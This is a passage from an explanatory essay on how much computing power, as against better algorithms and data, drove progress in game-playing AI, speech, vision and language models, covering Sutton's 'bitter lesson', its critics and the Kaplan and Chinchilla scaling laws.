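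Hsu thought further software work could have made Deep Blue two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead. By their rule of thumb, a tenfold speedup was worth 200 Elo points, so the speed they gave up was worth roughly 60 to 120 points. They evidently expected to gain more from knowledge. This was an unmeasured judgment, but the people making it had the fastest chess machine in the world. With the methods of the time, beating Kasparov in 1997 required a great deal of computing power, yet the designers did not regard computing power as their main constraint.

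### Why the same search failed in Go

Alpha-beta search never produced a strong Go program, partly because Go has so many possible moves in each position. With ideal pruning, searching Deep Blue's 40 billion positions would reach about nine plies in Go, and searching a hundred times as many would add fewer than two more.

Branching explains only part of Go's difficulty, since a nine-ply search is enough for strong chess. Go positions are also harder to evaluate. A chess program can get a usable score by counting pieces, but in Go all stones are alike, and whether a group survives may depend on moves far in the future. Minimax passes scores up from the bottom of the tree, so if those scores are poor, the result at the top is poor too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go.

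The breakthrough in Go came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. To estimate how good a position is, the program plays the game out to the end many times with largely random moves and calculates the share of wins. This avoids evaluating unfinished positions directly, and the winner of a finished game is easy to determine. The program gives more playouts to the moves that have done best so far, so it looks far ahead along promising lines and searches the rest only a little. A program using this method soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9 × 9 board.

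Extra computing power now helped Go programs about as much as it helped chess programs. In experiments that Grace collected, doubling the number of playouts added around 100 Elo points, though the gains shrank as the number grew. Better software helped too. In one of the experiments, MoGo, then a leading program, needed only 64 playouts per move to match a weaker program, FatMan, using 1,024.

AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built, combined tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 the next year. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. (Their first author is Neil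 Thompson, an economist at MIT, not Ken Thompson of Belle.)

The first AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself:

1. A neural network looks at the board, estimates who will win, and gives each possible move a probability of being good.
2. A tree search uses these estimates to look ahead. The moves it settles on are better than the network's first guesses.
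3. The program plays games against itself with the help of the search. It then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the eventual winner.
4. The improved network makes the next round of searches better, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,135, compared with about 3,800 for the best human player, according to Thompson and colleagues. The forum post *On AI and Compute* puts AlphaGo Zero's training at about 10^23 operations, roughly the same as GPT-3's three years later. A person would need about 300 years to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero played before it surpassed its predecessor.

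Go only partly supports the case for compute. Once researchers had a method that could use more computation, programs passed the best humans within about ten years. But the brute-force search that won at chess would not have won at Go on any computer anyone could have built.

### Trading training for search

AlphaGo Zero used computation both to train its network and to search during a game. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other. Jones used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, because it has simple rules and works on a board of any size. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games.

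Between random play and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time. Each increase in board size, such as from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Strength rose smoothly, though Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some point, as if a network had suddenly learned a key idea. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar relationship in Connect Four and Pentago.

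On the 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search compute to play equally well. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of compute and search takes 15 units per move. Using another 9,000 units for training reduces search to 1 unit per move. The extra training saves compute overall only after about 640 moves, so it is wasteful for a single game but well worth it for a program that will play thousands. Jones was surprised that the two were so easy to exchange, since he had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. He explains that search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

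More training can replace search only until the program no longer searches at all, and more search eventually stops helping a given network. The same rate of exchange may not hold in a more complicated game, but developers of language models now face a similar choice between longer training and longer reasoning.

### How much of the progress came from hardware

Computers and chess programs improved over the same decades, so it is hard to separate their contributions to playing strength. Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn noticed that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 Elo points for every additional ply that faster hardware let them search. They also estimated that searching one more ply adds about 200 points, so hardware seemed to account for all of the improvement. Grace found this implausible because it would mean that software had made no progress in eleven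 years. When she compared two versions of the program Rybka on the same hardware, the newer one was about 200 points stronger than the 2006 version.

Grace's own method was to take the total improvement in a field and subtract what faster hardware would probably have produced. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and her noisy estimates were consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of that. Her results for Go were similar. She also looked at physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, machine learning, logical satisfiability solvers (which look for a way to make a set of logical conditions true), and mixed integer programming solvers (which businesses use for planning). Across the six domains, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms contributed roughly a third to a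 half of the total improvement.

Satisfiability solvers improved by only 5% to 15% a year on competition problems, while some algorithms for mixed integer programming doubled in speed every year. Grace warns that people tend to draw attention to the fields where algorithms have improved fastest, such as mixed integer programming, so her figures may overstate software's typical contribution.

A more direct approach is to test how well a new program would play on old hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum writer called hippke gave Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, less and less computation. At 68 million instructions per second, it fell to Kasparov's level of about 2,850 points. A 486 home computer from 1994 could run 70 million. Three years later, Deep Blue did more than 100,000 times as much work per second, by Hsu's conversion. With better software, chess computers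 of the 1990s could have played far better than they did. Hippke compared Stockfish's results with those of the programs that ran on ordinary computers and estimated a hardware overhang of two to three orders of magnitude, or about ten years.

Neural networks may leave less of an overhang. On slow machines, the neural chess program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach the same strength, according to hippke. Training its network also took far more computation than running it, so the computers of 1994 could not have trained such a program, though they might have been able to run it.

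The reverse test is to run old programs on new computers. Paul Christiano offered prizes for such experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), and hippke responded with *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Between 2013 and 2021, a good home processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving the 2013 version eight times as much computation added 189 Elo points. That was half of the 379-point gap between it and the 2021 version on a rating list of many programs, or 30% of the gap measured in games between versions of Stockfish. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the new one.

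Over a longer period, hardware seemed to matter less. hippke ran 1,911 games between Stockfish 13 and Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern machine. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest. hippke inferred from the result that about 200 times as much computation had raised Rebel's rating by only 274 points, or 23% of the total improvement since the mid-1990s.

That percentage depends on the order of the two upgrades. It describes upgrading the hardware first, while still running the old program. The result for Stockfish 8 on a 486 gives a rough idea of what happens when the program is upgraded first.

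| | Rebel 6 | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Home computer of the mid-1990s | 2,415 | about 2,850 |
| Modern computer | 2,689 | 3,630 |

The new hardware added 274 points to the old program but about 780 to the new one. Hardware accounts for about 64% of the total gain if the software changes first, but 23% if the hardware does. These figures are approximate because they come from different rating lists and two versions of Stockfish. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that no single percentage can be right, since better software and faster hardware each increase the gain from the other.

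### Five fields compared

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power over time in five fields, instead of replaying games. For each field, they fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. The three practical fields were weather forecasting, protein shape prediction, and oil exploration. Moravec had also named oil exploration as an exception to the "big freeze" because it repaid the cost of large computers.

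| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go, since 1990 | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | error about 0.3 °F smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Offshore exploration wells drilled by BP | 33 | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

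In all five, steady improvement accompanied exponential growth in computing power. The percentages can overstate hardware's contribution, because if software improves at the same time, a line fitted to hardware alone also includes the effect of software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this when they credit computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it. This is probably why their figure for chess is 88%, while hippke's tests with old programs give 23% to 50%.

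The paper's own checks also support this. When it compared changes in performance with changes in computing power, instead of comparing two rising trends, the gain in chess dropped from 242 points to 93, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. The Go result held up much better, at 209 points and 24%. The paper notes that this test is demanding, because programmers may need time to make use of new hardware.

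The protein figure is based on five systems, including DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which used new methods as well as more computation. Thompson and colleagues also report a test in which the Rosetta@home project ran the same software for longer. On the hardest proteins, the fitted gain from ten times the computation was 0.3 points out of 100. They describe this gain as 3% in the text, but even 3 points would be less than half of the 6.7 in the main analysis.

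The estimate for BP depends on two large, opposing trends. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year, which by this estimate would have raised its success rate by about 10 percentage points annually. The estimate also includes an offsetting decline of 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. Such trends are hard to separate with data from a single company.

The evidence that computing power has a real effect is still strong, because it doesn't depend on these correlations. Ken Thompson and Heinz changed only the search depth in their chess experiments, and weather services test whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before they pay for a larger computer. But the correlations can't show how much of the historical improvement would have happened with faster computers and unchanged programs.

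## Sutton's "bitter lesson" and how much was known beforehand

Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known statement of the historical claim. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Many people have since used the essay to justify building ever larger language models.

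### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers usually plan a project as if their computing power will stay the same. On that assumption, almost the only way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation becomes available. Sutton says that the history of AI has repeatedly followed four steps:

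1. Researchers try to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

The third step is essential. Suppose expert knowledge makes a program as good as a plain program that uses ten times as much computation. If the price of computation halves every two years, the plain program will match the expert program's present performance on the same budget in under seven years. But the expert program can run on the new computers too, so it would still be ahead. The plain program overtakes it only if built-in knowledge makes it harder to use more computation.

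Sutton concedes that the two approaches need not conflict, but thinks they usually do. Researchers who work on one have less time for the other, and they become committed to their choice. Built-in knowledge also makes programs more complicated, which makes it harder to apply general methods to them. He thinks programmers should build in only the methods for discovering knowledge, because the world is too complex for them to write down its contents.

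Sutton's evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess and Go only partly support his argument, because Deep Blue's designers prioritized chess knowledge over speed and brute-force search never won at Go.

### Speech recognition

According to Sutton, speech recognition programs that used statistics and much more computation won a competition in the 1970s against programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. The statistical programs used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of hidden states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. The program estimates these probabilities from recordings, then searches for the words most likely to have produced the sounds in a new recording.

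The competition was a five-year program that the US defense research agency DARPA funded from 1971. Its planners recommended using more kinds of knowledge, from acoustics to meaning. The goal was to understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and errors of meaning below 10%, using about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. A typical AI machine of the time, running one million instructions per second, would have needed five minutes to process each second of speech.

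James and Janet Baker did develop a program based on hidden Markov models, called Dragon, at Carnegie Mellon University in 1974. But the winner in 1976 was Harpy, by the graduate student Bruce Lowerre, as the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* recounts. Harpy used beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial interpretations at each step. It also relied on a constrained grammar, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*. Harpy therefore combined search with built-in knowledge, so its win was not the victory of statistical learning that Sutton describes.

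That victory came later and more slowly. A group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek had worked on the statistical approach since 1972, while most researchers were still writing rules. By 1985 Robert Mercer, a member of the group, was telling colleagues that "there is no data like more data", according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*. Sutton is right about the direction of change over several decades. But hidden Markov models, the general method of the 1980s, later lost to deep neural networks, which built in even less human knowledge. Someone who had learned the bitter lesson in 1985 could easily have chosen the wrong statistical method.

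### Language and the value of data

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) measured the benefits of scale in language processing unusually early. Banko and Brill worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. Before trying cleverer algorithms, they tested what happened when they trained existing ones on far more text.

Banko and Brill's programs had to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text contains the right answers, so a program can hide a word, guess it and check the guess without human help. Developers later used much the same method to train language models on text from across the internet. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. Each tenfold increase in text improved accuracy by roughly the same amount, and accuracy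 was still rising at a billion words.

Their companion paper, Banko and Brill's *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, shows how misleading small experiments could be. The worst of five programs, when trained on about 20 million words, beat the best one trained on a million. The ranking also changed as the training data grew. A trivial program that mostly counted which word had appeared between the same two neighbors was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion.

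Researchers had some reason to think that more text would help little. They typically trained on a million words or less, and up to that size performance curves seemed to be leveling off. This was partly an illusion. If each tenfold increase in text helps as much as the last, the curve will still seem to flatten on a graph with an ordinary scale.

More text could not fix every error. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one program still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained an informative word that the program had never seen in training, so more text might have helped. In another 42%, the few neighboring words that the program considered did not contain the answer, so fixing those errors required a better method that could use more context.

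The text also needed correct labels. Banko and Brill trained ten versions of a program on a million words, had them label more text, and kept only the examples on which all ten agreed.

| Training text | Accuracy on "then" and "than" | Accuracy on "among" and "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct labels | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus machine labels from 10 million words | 96.2% | 83.4% |
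| The same, plus machine labels from 100 million words | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| The same, plus machine labels from 500 million words | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words with correct labels | 98.8% | 90.2% |

Machine labels helped at first but then made the programs worse, probably because the examples that all ten versions agreed on were not a representative sample. The benefit in these experiments came from correctly labeled data. Processing more data takes more computation, but extra computation without good data would not have had the same effect.

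Eight years later, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, generalized the point in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), arguing that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They also described a program for filling holes in photographs. It worked poorly with thousands of stored pictures, so a researcher who stopped there would have rejected it, but it worked quite well with millions.

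Halevy and colleagues were right about data and right to recommend methods that can learn from unlabeled text, but wrong about which method would use it best. They favored huge tables of short word sequences over abstract representations that a program derives for itself, which they thought were hard to learn and tended to lose information. The neural networks behind today's language models depend on such representations.

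Tables of word sequences become less adequate as the sequences get longer, because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^25 possible five-word sequences, while Google's largest collection in 2006 contained about 10^12 words of text. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but the number of sensible ones also grows steeply with length, so no collection of text could cover every sensible paragraph.

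### Computer vision and AlexNet

In computer vision, the breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained at the University of Toronto. They entered it in a contest where programs had five guesses to identify the main object in a photograph. AlexNet failed about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed formulas for describing small patches of an image. One of these formulas was SIFT, which Sutton gives as an example of discarded human knowledge.

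AlexNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image and learns from examples which patterns to look for. Researchers had used such networks since the 1980s. The Toronto team trained theirs on 1.2 million labeled photographs in less than a week, using two graphics processors made for video games. This is a good example of an old method that needed better hardware to work well. But the team also needed people to label the photographs, and it used new techniques that sped up training and kept the network from merely memorizing its examples.

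The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* mentions a study of papers from 20 years of a major computer vision conference, which found "strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. The study shows what researchers chose to do, but not whether following the principles made them successful. The article also reports a comparison in reinforcement learning, in which general techniques for stabilizing training beat techniques designed for that field. This is more direct evidence, though it supports general methods rather than large amounts of computation.

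### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Many experts before 2012 doubted that brute force would work, and some of them had good reasons. In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI as an outsider. In his survey for the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he blamed much of the field's disappointing record on the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger.

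Early programs for proving theorems searched for a chain of logical steps from the axioms to the theorem. With ten possible choices at each step, a five-step proof requires searching up to 100,000 chains, and a twenty-step proof up to 10^20. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. Lighthill reported that the researchers most involved had come to stress how quickly this growth canceled out any advantage from faster computers.

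Search in chess also grows exponentially, but brute force worked there because a chess program plays better with each additional move it looks ahead, so an incomplete search is still useful. A proof that stops three steps short, however, doesn't establish the theorem. Whether brute force works therefore depends on whether a partial search gets a partly useful result.

Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when their designers put in a large amount of detailed knowledge. His main example was Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. His conclusion was a fair summary of the evidence in 1972. His report made British academics and funders lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

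Lighthill was much less successful at predicting what learning could do. He thought that programs could learn to recognize spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and that recognizing handwriting was "completely out of reach". He blamed these limits on the combinatorial explosion too. But training a neural network starts with a poor guess at its settings and improves it through many small corrections, so it does not have to try every combination.

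John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed many ways to reduce it. He expected master-level chess to require both better tree search and programs that recognized the patterns behind "chess ideas". But Ken Thompson's Belle reached master level in 1983 mainly by searching deeper.

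McCarthy also listed approaches that researchers had tried and tentatively rejected, including random search and sequence extrapolation. Random search alone never became a practical route to general AI, but language models use a much more powerful form of sequence extrapolation, since developers train them to predict what comes next in a text. Both approaches had failed on the computers of the time, and nobody could tell from those failures which one would improve with scale.

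### What people knew before 2012

Some researchers knew before 2012 that more computation helps. Moravec had argued for it since the 1970s, chess programmers had measured it, and Mercer and his colleagues had seen the benefits of data in speech recognition. But this was not the general opinion. In *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Sutton recalled that researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they relied only on general principles, whereas "strong" methods contained human knowledge.

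It was much harder to know which method would keep improving. One promising candidate was TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s that taught itself backgammon and reached the level of the best human players. Sutton describes AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up version of the same process, with an innovation in search. The connection is easy to see in retrospect, but in 1995 someone who believed in computing power could also have bet on faster theorem provers, bigger tables of word sequences, or deeper brute-force search in Go, and would have been disappointed.

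More training data can make a helpful technique harmful. Banko and Brill found that combining the votes of several programs improved accuracy when there was little training text. Beyond a million words it helped little, and on the largest texts it lowered accuracy.

Nobody knew how far the improvement would go. Moravec expected affordable hardware equal to the brain by 1986, which was decades too early. Sutton's essay contains no forecast of what a given amount of computation will achieve, and in 2025 he said he had been surprised by the success of neural networks at language, the most famous apparent example of the bitter lesson.

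The claim that brute force has been "known for decades" to work is therefore true only in a limited sense. Some people correctly believed that computation was underrated, but they did not have a method that they knew would reach human-level AI given enough hardware.

### How much human design remains

Within days of Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that researchers had moved human ingenuity elsewhere instead of removing it. Convolutional networks label images well partly because people designed them to recognize an object anywhere in the picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would need vastly more computation. People also choose each network's design and training method, and they add knowledge to the training data by labeling it.

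Brooks thought that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including data, energy and human effort. Large training runs were already too expensive for most universities. Chips were improving more slowly, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He also noted that networks lacked knowledge that keeps people from making certain mistakes. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which people don't do because they know stop signs are red.

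Brooks was right about how much human work remained, but some of it later proved unnecessary. In 2020, researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and has no convolutional layers. It was slightly worse than good convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when it had first been trained on hundreds of millions. Built-in knowledge had been most valuable when data was scarce, as one would expect from Sutton's second and third steps. Brooks's warning about cost was correct for universities, but large companies spent much more anyway.

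The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen found the same mixture in Sutton's own examples. Deep Blue evaluated chess positions with about 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature, for a rook behind a pawn that may soon capture another pawn, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method, which uses no such knowledge, would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers. Even if general methods always win in the end, researchers can't conclude from that what will work best over the next five or ten years.

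Nielsen also relays an exchange with two scientists who apply machine learning to physics. Kyle Cranmer said that some problems are nearly hopeless unless the designers build in the symmetries of the physical laws. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This is a useful limit on Sutton's claim, because people know the symmetries of physics exactly but can't write down exact rules for recognizing a cat.

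Convolution and the transformer, the network design behind current language models, were themselves ideas. Sutton could reply that they are general methods for learning, unlike a list of facts about chess. The reply works well for the transformer, which researchers have used for text, images and proteins. It works less well for convolution, which makes the specific assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image.

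In either case, someone had to invent the method before more computation could help. In Sutton's account of speech recognition, the breakthrough came only when researchers had both the computation and a way to make good use of it. In the interview, Patel suggested a modest reading of the essay, that researchers' hand-tuning works but scales much worse than computation, and Sutton agreed. On this reading, the bitter lesson is advice about which ideas to look for. It does not imply that ideas are plentiful or that hardware is the only thing missing.

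### The choice of examples

Sutton's four cases are all successes, so they cannot show how often the approach fails. A fair test would list the general, computation-heavy methods that researchers backed at a given time and then count how many succeeded. The list for 1970 would include logical theorem provers and random search. It would also include general problem-solving schemes whose inventors, according to McCarthy, published predictions that did not come true.

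The successes also cannot show how much computation contributed, because methods and computers improved together, as they did in chess. Banko and Brill's experiments are better evidence because they varied the scale while keeping the methods fixed.

Nielsen objects that Sutton also left out whole classes of problems. Pocket calculators do not use deep learning, and better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips to factoring large numbers. Nielsen thinks that excluding these as non-AI problems comes close to defining AI as whatever people cannot program by hand, which would make the lesson true almost automatically. Language models can now write conventional software, but that software still does its arithmetic in the ordinary way. Even a very general learner may find that a specialized algorithm is the best tool.

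### Sutton's doubts about language models

By 2025 many people regarded large language models as the best example of the bitter lesson. The economist Brad DeLong wrote in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* that they had proved it truer than Sutton would have dared imagine, at least for problems that resemble search and learning. Sutton was not so sure, telling Patel that language models clearly use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

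Sutton objects mainly to what language models learn from. They learn to produce text similar to what people wrote, rather than learning by acting, observing what happens and adjusting. He thinks such a model has no real goal, and so no standard by which one response is better than another. After training, it also does not change when events differ from what it predicted. The world is too large to teach in advance, so a useful system would have to keep learning while in use.

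Patel replied that imitation is a good starting point for learning from experience. A program that learns from rewards can learn only if it sometimes succeeds, and one that starts from nothing would almost never produce a correct mathematical proof. A language model trained on many proofs will produce some correct ones, which developers can then reward. Patel pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also argued that people learn much of what they know by imitation, including complicated skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic.

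Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a program can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to discover the consequences of an action in the world. He granted that one could always start with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly, because people got locked into the first approach.

The history of Go partly supports both men. AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo without using human games, as Sutton would expect, but AlphaGo, which did use them, was the first to beat a champion. About a week after the interview, Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected language models to reach AGI first, and that the successors they build would almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

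Language models have since proved mathematical results that had long been open problems, so combining imitation with rewards was clearly not a dead end in mathematics. This does not settle the dispute, because Sutton had treated mathematics as a separate case, and current systems are still weak at continual learning.

Sutton's own views count against the sufficiency claim, which people cite him to support. He told Patel that AI has no good automatic methods for making what a program learns in one situation carry over well to others. When current systems generalize well, he thinks it is because researchers tinkered until they found a design that did. If he is right, more chips will not be enough, because an important idea is still missing. Sutskever, one of the creators of AlexNet, has also come to stress new ideas. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025),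 he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research to follow.

Patel also asked whether the lesson would still hold after AGI. Hand-built solutions have scaled badly because they depend on human researchers, whose number grows slowly. If AI systems could do the same work, the supply of researchers would grow as fast as computation, and hand-crafted programs might become worthwhile again. Sutton doubted that such systems would gain much from one another's expertise, since AlphaZero had improved by doing without human knowledge. But he called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

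## How model performance rises with training compute

It is uncertain how much computation contributed to progress in chess, speech and vision, but its effect is easier to isolate in language models. Since 2020, researchers have trained hundreds of them by the same method with different amounts of compute and fitted formulas to the results.

### Parameters, tokens and the factor of six

A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In a stage called pretraining, developers train it on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

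Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive a simple rule for its cost:

1. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. This takes two operations per parameter for each token.
2. To work out how to adjust the parameters, the computer goes back through the network, which takes about twice as much computation, or four more operations per parameter.
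3. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 175 billion × 300 billion). A developer with ten times as much compute can build a larger network, train it on more text, or do some of both.

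### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Researchers measure prediction error by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. The loss would be 0 for a model that always gave the right token a 100% chance, and 2.3 for one that always gave it a 10% chance.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed power laws. When the other inputs were plentiful, it was proportional to N^−0.076, D^−0.095 or C^−0.050, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and C is the compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times as much compute, used efficiently, cut it by 11%. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

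"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) gave advice that turned out to be wrong. It recommended that developers with ten times as much compute make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built ever larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that, as compute increases, parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every training run for the same length, so their results from partway through a run were worse than those of a run planned to end at that point. To test their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter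 of Gopher's parameters, was trained on more than four times as much text, and did better on nearly every test.

The formula they fitted has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite network and the third is the penalty for having finite text. Hoffmann and colleagues published values for the constants, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and found that these values fitted poorly. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

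L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The two exponents are nearly equal, which is why parameters and tokens should grow together. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

### A worked example

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the corrected formula gives 0.081 for the parameter term and 0.075 for the text term, so the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.157 = 1.974. To use ten times as much compute, we multiply both the parameters and the tokens by the square root of 10, about 3.16, and to use a hundred times as much, we multiply both by 10.

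| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |

Ten times as much compute lowers the total loss by 2.7%, and a hundred times as much lowers it by 4.4%. The reducible part of the loss shrinks by about a third with each tenfold increase. With a hundred times as much compute, the geometric average of the probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%.

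These figures depend heavily on the estimate of the irreducible loss. With the original constants, which put it at 1.69, the total loss falls by 3.5% and 6.0%. The two estimates of the irreducible loss differ by 0.12, more than the entire reduction in loss from a hundredfold increase in compute. The 2020 law has no irreducible loss and predicts reductions of 11% and 21%, though it was based on much smaller models. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of this in their data.

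Both laws now only partly describe how companies train models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing the training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users often trains a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Companies also follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on practice tasks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, scaling laws for that stage remain largely unpublished.

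### From predicting text to doing tasks

The loss formula predicts how well a model guesses the next token, not whether it can write a program or prove a theorem. A small improvement in loss can come with a large improvement in overall skill and no improvement in a particular skill. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97, a difference of little more than 1%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60.0% correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%, but Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

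Averaging explains much of this. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 5% chance to giving it a 95% chance. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.003. It could reduce its loss by the same amount by getting slightly better at predicting the text of advertisements.

Gwern Branwen's scaling hypothesis links lower loss to general ability. A network first learns simple patterns such as spelling and grammar. After that, more of its remaining errors are in places where a good prediction requires knowledge or reasoning. For example, a model has to do addition to correctly continue the sentence "The train leaves at 14:20 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at". Branwen argues that if developers keep lowering the loss, the network will have to learn to reason about whatever people write about.

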